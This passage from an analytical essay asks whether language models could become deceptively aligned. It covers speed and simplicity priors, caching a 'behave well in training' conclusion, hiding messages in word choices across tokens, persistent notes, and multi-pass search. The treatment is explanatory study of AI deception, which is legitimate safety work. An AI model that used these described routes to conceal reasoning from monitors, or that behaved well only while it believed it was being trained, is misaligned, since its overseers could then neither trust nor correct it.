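Ngo's original post responded to people who appeal to speed. *Deception I Ain't Got Time for That* proposes a speed prior, a bias in training towards programs that run quickly. A deceptive program may manipulate the process that checks it, so the post suggests making such programs less likely in the first place. The idea is that deception takes extra time, so a bias towards speed would count against it.

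*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* distinguishes two ways in which deceptive models could arise:

- **Path dependence:** a model acquires some objective during training, then learns enough about its situation to resist any further change to that objective.
- **Malign priors:** training favors a network with the simplest possible objective, which would earn no reward if the network pursued it openly. The objective survives only because the network deceives.

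The post argues that a well-tuned speed prior can largely prevent deception from malign priors. If so, path dependence would be the main remaining risk, and developers could concentrate on early training.

Ngo thought that deception would cost very little time. A model that had to work out the case for deception in every episode would be much slower, but it could work it out a few times, remember the conclusion and recall it when it was relevant. Suppose that the full reasoning costs as much as 20 look-ups, and that the model goes through it in 1,000 of a million training episodes and looks up the result in the rest. The average cost per episode is

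$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 20 + 999{,}000 \times 1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 1.019 \text{ look-ups}$$

Ngo made a similar point about simplicity. An advanced system would store a vast number of facts and heuristics, and a rule such as "when you see X, start the takeover plan" would be a tiny part of them. Pressure towards simplicity strong enough to remove this rule would probably also remove most of the system's knowledge.

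Storing the conclusion also reduces the depth a pass needs. If the weights already contain the rule "in training, do the task", the model only has to recognize that it is in training and act, which takes two rounds instead of four. The depth objection would then have little force against deception in later passes.

But the conclusion has to get into the weights somehow. One commenter found it far from obvious that gradient descent would put it there, and the skeptic found this totally implausible for a language model. A reply pointed to the backward pass, the calculation after each forward pass that works out how to change every weight to improve the score. If deceptive reasoning helped to produce a good output, the update would strengthen the weights behind it. This makes several assumptions:

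1. **The reasoning has to happen first.** Gradient descent can strengthen only what the network already does, at least in part. If the model reasons without writing, its first deceptive thought has to fit into a pass with nothing stored to help it.
2. **It has to improve the output.** If the model would have written "purple" anyway, reasoning its way to "purple" gains it almost nothing.
3. **The update has to strengthen the general conclusion.** It could instead just make "purple" more likely after this particular text.
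4. **The conclusion has to come back when it matters.** This includes situations that are unlike the ones in which the model stored it.

The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Deceptive reasoning improves a model's score only if the model would otherwise have pursued its own goal and done the task badly. Training could also raise that model's score by weakening the goal. Caching lets a model maintain deception with little computation, but it doesn't explain why training would produce deception rather than correct the goal. One commenter, who thought the skeptic's doubts reasonable, expected deception mainly where it explains patterns in the data well, such as when a model learns from people who hide their political intentions and developers then train it with human feedback. The commenter expected about as much deception as one would see in a young person, not a master schemer.

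A model could get around the first assumption in two ways. It could learn the argument from the many papers and posts about deceptive alignment on the internet, and would then only have to apply it to itself. It could also reach the conclusion in a written chain of thought, where depth is much less of a problem, and later training could teach it to skip the written steps. The multiplication model that Bai and colleagues examined shows that training can move written steps into a network's layers, at least in arithmetic. This could happen unintentionally whenever training rewards correct answers and favors short ones.

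A model that has stored the argument may still not act on it. Ngo suggested that the balance between two tendencies, conservatism and systematization, might matter more than speed or simplicity. A conservative agent tends to do what it has done before, while a systematizing agent follows simple arguments. Suppose someone is convinced that they should accept a double-or-nothing bet on everything they own if they have a 60% chance of winning. When offered the bet, a conservative person may refuse because it feels crazy, while a systematizer takes it. Similarly, a model could contain a good argument for turning on its developers but also have thousands of learned habits that outweigh it. Leela sometimes finds a winning sacrifice in its middle layers and then plays a safe move. Ngo didn't know how to make this idea precise.

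The number of steps deception needs is also separate from how likely deception is. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that deceptive alignment has less than a 1% chance of emerging by default in transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly). Someone could accept both the six steps and the caching argument and still agree with this estimate, because both start from a model that already has a conflicting goal and knows it is in training. The disagreement may be about how often training produces such a model.

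### What one pass can leave for the next

The skeptic accepted that a language model can plan over many passes, multiply long numbers if it writes out enough steps, and imitate people who plot to seize power. But the skeptic complained that people see these abilities in a long answer and wrongly credit them to a single pass. That is fair, but it is also wrong to assume that a thousand passes together have the same limits as one.

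The skeptic focused on one pass because a deceptive model has to hide its reasoning, and anyone can read what it writes between passes. That makes the single pass a sensible unit for asking what a model can conceal, but not for asking what it can plan. Even for concealment, it matters what a pass can leave behind for later ones. A conclusion such as "behave well for now" could be stored in several places:

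| Where | How it gets there | How long it lasts | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training reinforces it | Until later training changes it | Researchers with tools such as probes, with difficulty |
| Stored activations | An earlier pass computes it | Until the system discards them, often at the end of a conversation | Researchers with tools such as probes, with difficulty |
| Chain of thought | Earlier passes write it | As long as the text stays in the input | Anyone with access, if the wording is clear |
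| Notes and files | The model saves them | Until someone deletes them | Anyone with access, if the wording is clear |

When a transformer processes a token, it stores some of each layer's activations, which attention heads use when processing later tokens. If layer 30 works out from the first paragraph of a prompt that the situation is a test, layer 31 can use that result for every token that follows. The model doesn't have to work it out again, so recognizing training (step 2 of the six in the table) could take almost no computation after the first time.

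Stored activations don't make a standard transformer any deeper. Layer 10 of a later token can't use what layer 30 computed for an earlier one, because each layer can use only results from the layers below it. A chain of reasoning can pass from token to token, but it has to move up through the layers as it does, and once it reaches the top, only the output token carries over to the bottom of the next pass. Recurrent designs can remove this restriction.

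A token chosen from 131,072 possibilities carries at most 17 bits of information, and much less if the text has to sound natural. But one bit is enough to distinguish "keep waiting" from "act now", and a model could spread a longer message over many tokens. If it had two equally natural wordings at each of 20 points in an answer, its choices could encode any one of about a million messages. Later passes would have to decode the message, so training would have to teach the same network both to write the code and to read it. This is possible in principle, but it requires more from training than the six steps do.

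A model that can save notes or files can avoid both the depth limit and the problem of getting a conclusion into its weights. It could reason at length once, write down what it decided, and read that at the start of every later session, without gradient descent having to reinforce anything. The disadvantage for a deceptive model is that its developers can read the notes too.

### A search written out as text

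Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, show how a series of passes can carry out an explicit search. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer entirely on text about board games. Given a chess position, the model lists legal moves with its estimated chance of winning after each, then names the best move. It can also write out the position after a move, so it doesn't need a separate program to track the board.

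They then trained the model further on written search trees. The method is minimax, in which a player assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the player, and picks the move with the best result on that assumption. For a search with a breadth of 4 and a depth of 2, the model does the following:

1. It lists the moves in the current position with its estimates, and selects the best four.
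2. It writes out the position after each of these moves, and selects the opponent's four best replies.
3. It writes out and evaluates the position after each reply, which makes 4 + 16 = 20 new positions in total.
4. It works back from the last positions to the first, and chooses a move.

Schultz and colleagues tested searches up to this size, and the model played better with a larger search budget. In a sample of 5,980 positions, it produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time. In one example with a breadth of 3 and a depth of 1, the model initially ranked a move to d6 highest. After searching one step further along its three best lines, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

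They describe this as a search within a single model call. One call produces a whole response, and the model runs a new forward pass for every token in it, so no single pass has to contain the whole search tree. One pass might output a move, another part of a board position, and another an estimate, and later passes take all of this text as input. Together the passes carry out the whole search, even though each has limited depth.

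The search loop can also run outside the model. Schultz and colleagues connected the same model to a separate tree-search program that called it for each new position. With 2,000 simulations per move, this raised its estimated chess rating from 2923 to 3209. A program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on its answers could do something similar for other tasks.

Schultz and colleagues had to teach the model to search this way. They built the training trees with evaluations from Stockfish, and they say that how to design good value functions for general conversation is still an open question. So the work shows that a search can be spread over many passes, but not that a model would learn to search for ways to deceive. The search is also completely readable in the transcript, including the move to d6, the capture on g6 and the estimates that changed the decision.

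### Do separate passes serve one goal?

A plan spread over many passes works only if the passes work toward the same goal. One commenter objected that nothing in ordinary language-model training makes them do so. Training scores each pass on how well it predicts the next token of an existing text. Choosing a word that would make later words easier to predict doesn't improve the score, because the later words come from the text regardless of the model's choice. Training does reward earlier passes for computing results that later passes can use, since errors on later tokens also adjust the computation at earlier ones. But this coordinates the passes only in predicting the text, which doesn't require them to share a goal.

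The same commenter saw an exception when training passes a reward back through many steps, and thought that almost all really useful models involve a reward of this kind. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete answer of T tokens, receives one reward, R, for the whole episode, and changes its weights in proportion to

$$R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier text})$$

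Each term in the sum is the weight change that would make one token more likely, and the same reward multiplies every term. Suppose a programming model opens a file at the start of a task, finds an error message in it, and uses the message 500 tokens later to fix a bug. The reward for the fix also makes opening the file more likely, even though opening it achieved nothing by itself. Many other tokens had no effect on the result, and their gains and losses tend to cancel out over many attempts. This leaves the model with a tendency to choose early words that prepare for later ones.

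Another, simpler reason to expect some consistency is that every pass runs the same weights on nearly the same text, so a goal stored in the weights is available to all of them. The passes can still disagree, since the same network can write a villain's lines and then a hero's. Hägele and colleagues found that inconsistency made up a larger share of models' errors when the models reasoned for longer.

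Rewarding whole episodes trains passes to work together within an episode, but deceptive alignment also requires trade-offs across episodes. The agent on the three-by-three grid gives up its own goal in two training episodes to reach it more often in later ones. Training that scores each episode separately never rewards such a sacrifice. So this kind of training explains how a thousand passes could work together on a task, but not how they would come to share an objective that extends beyond it. Such an objective would have to be a side effect, as when an agent learns to value keys that are useful only for opening chests.
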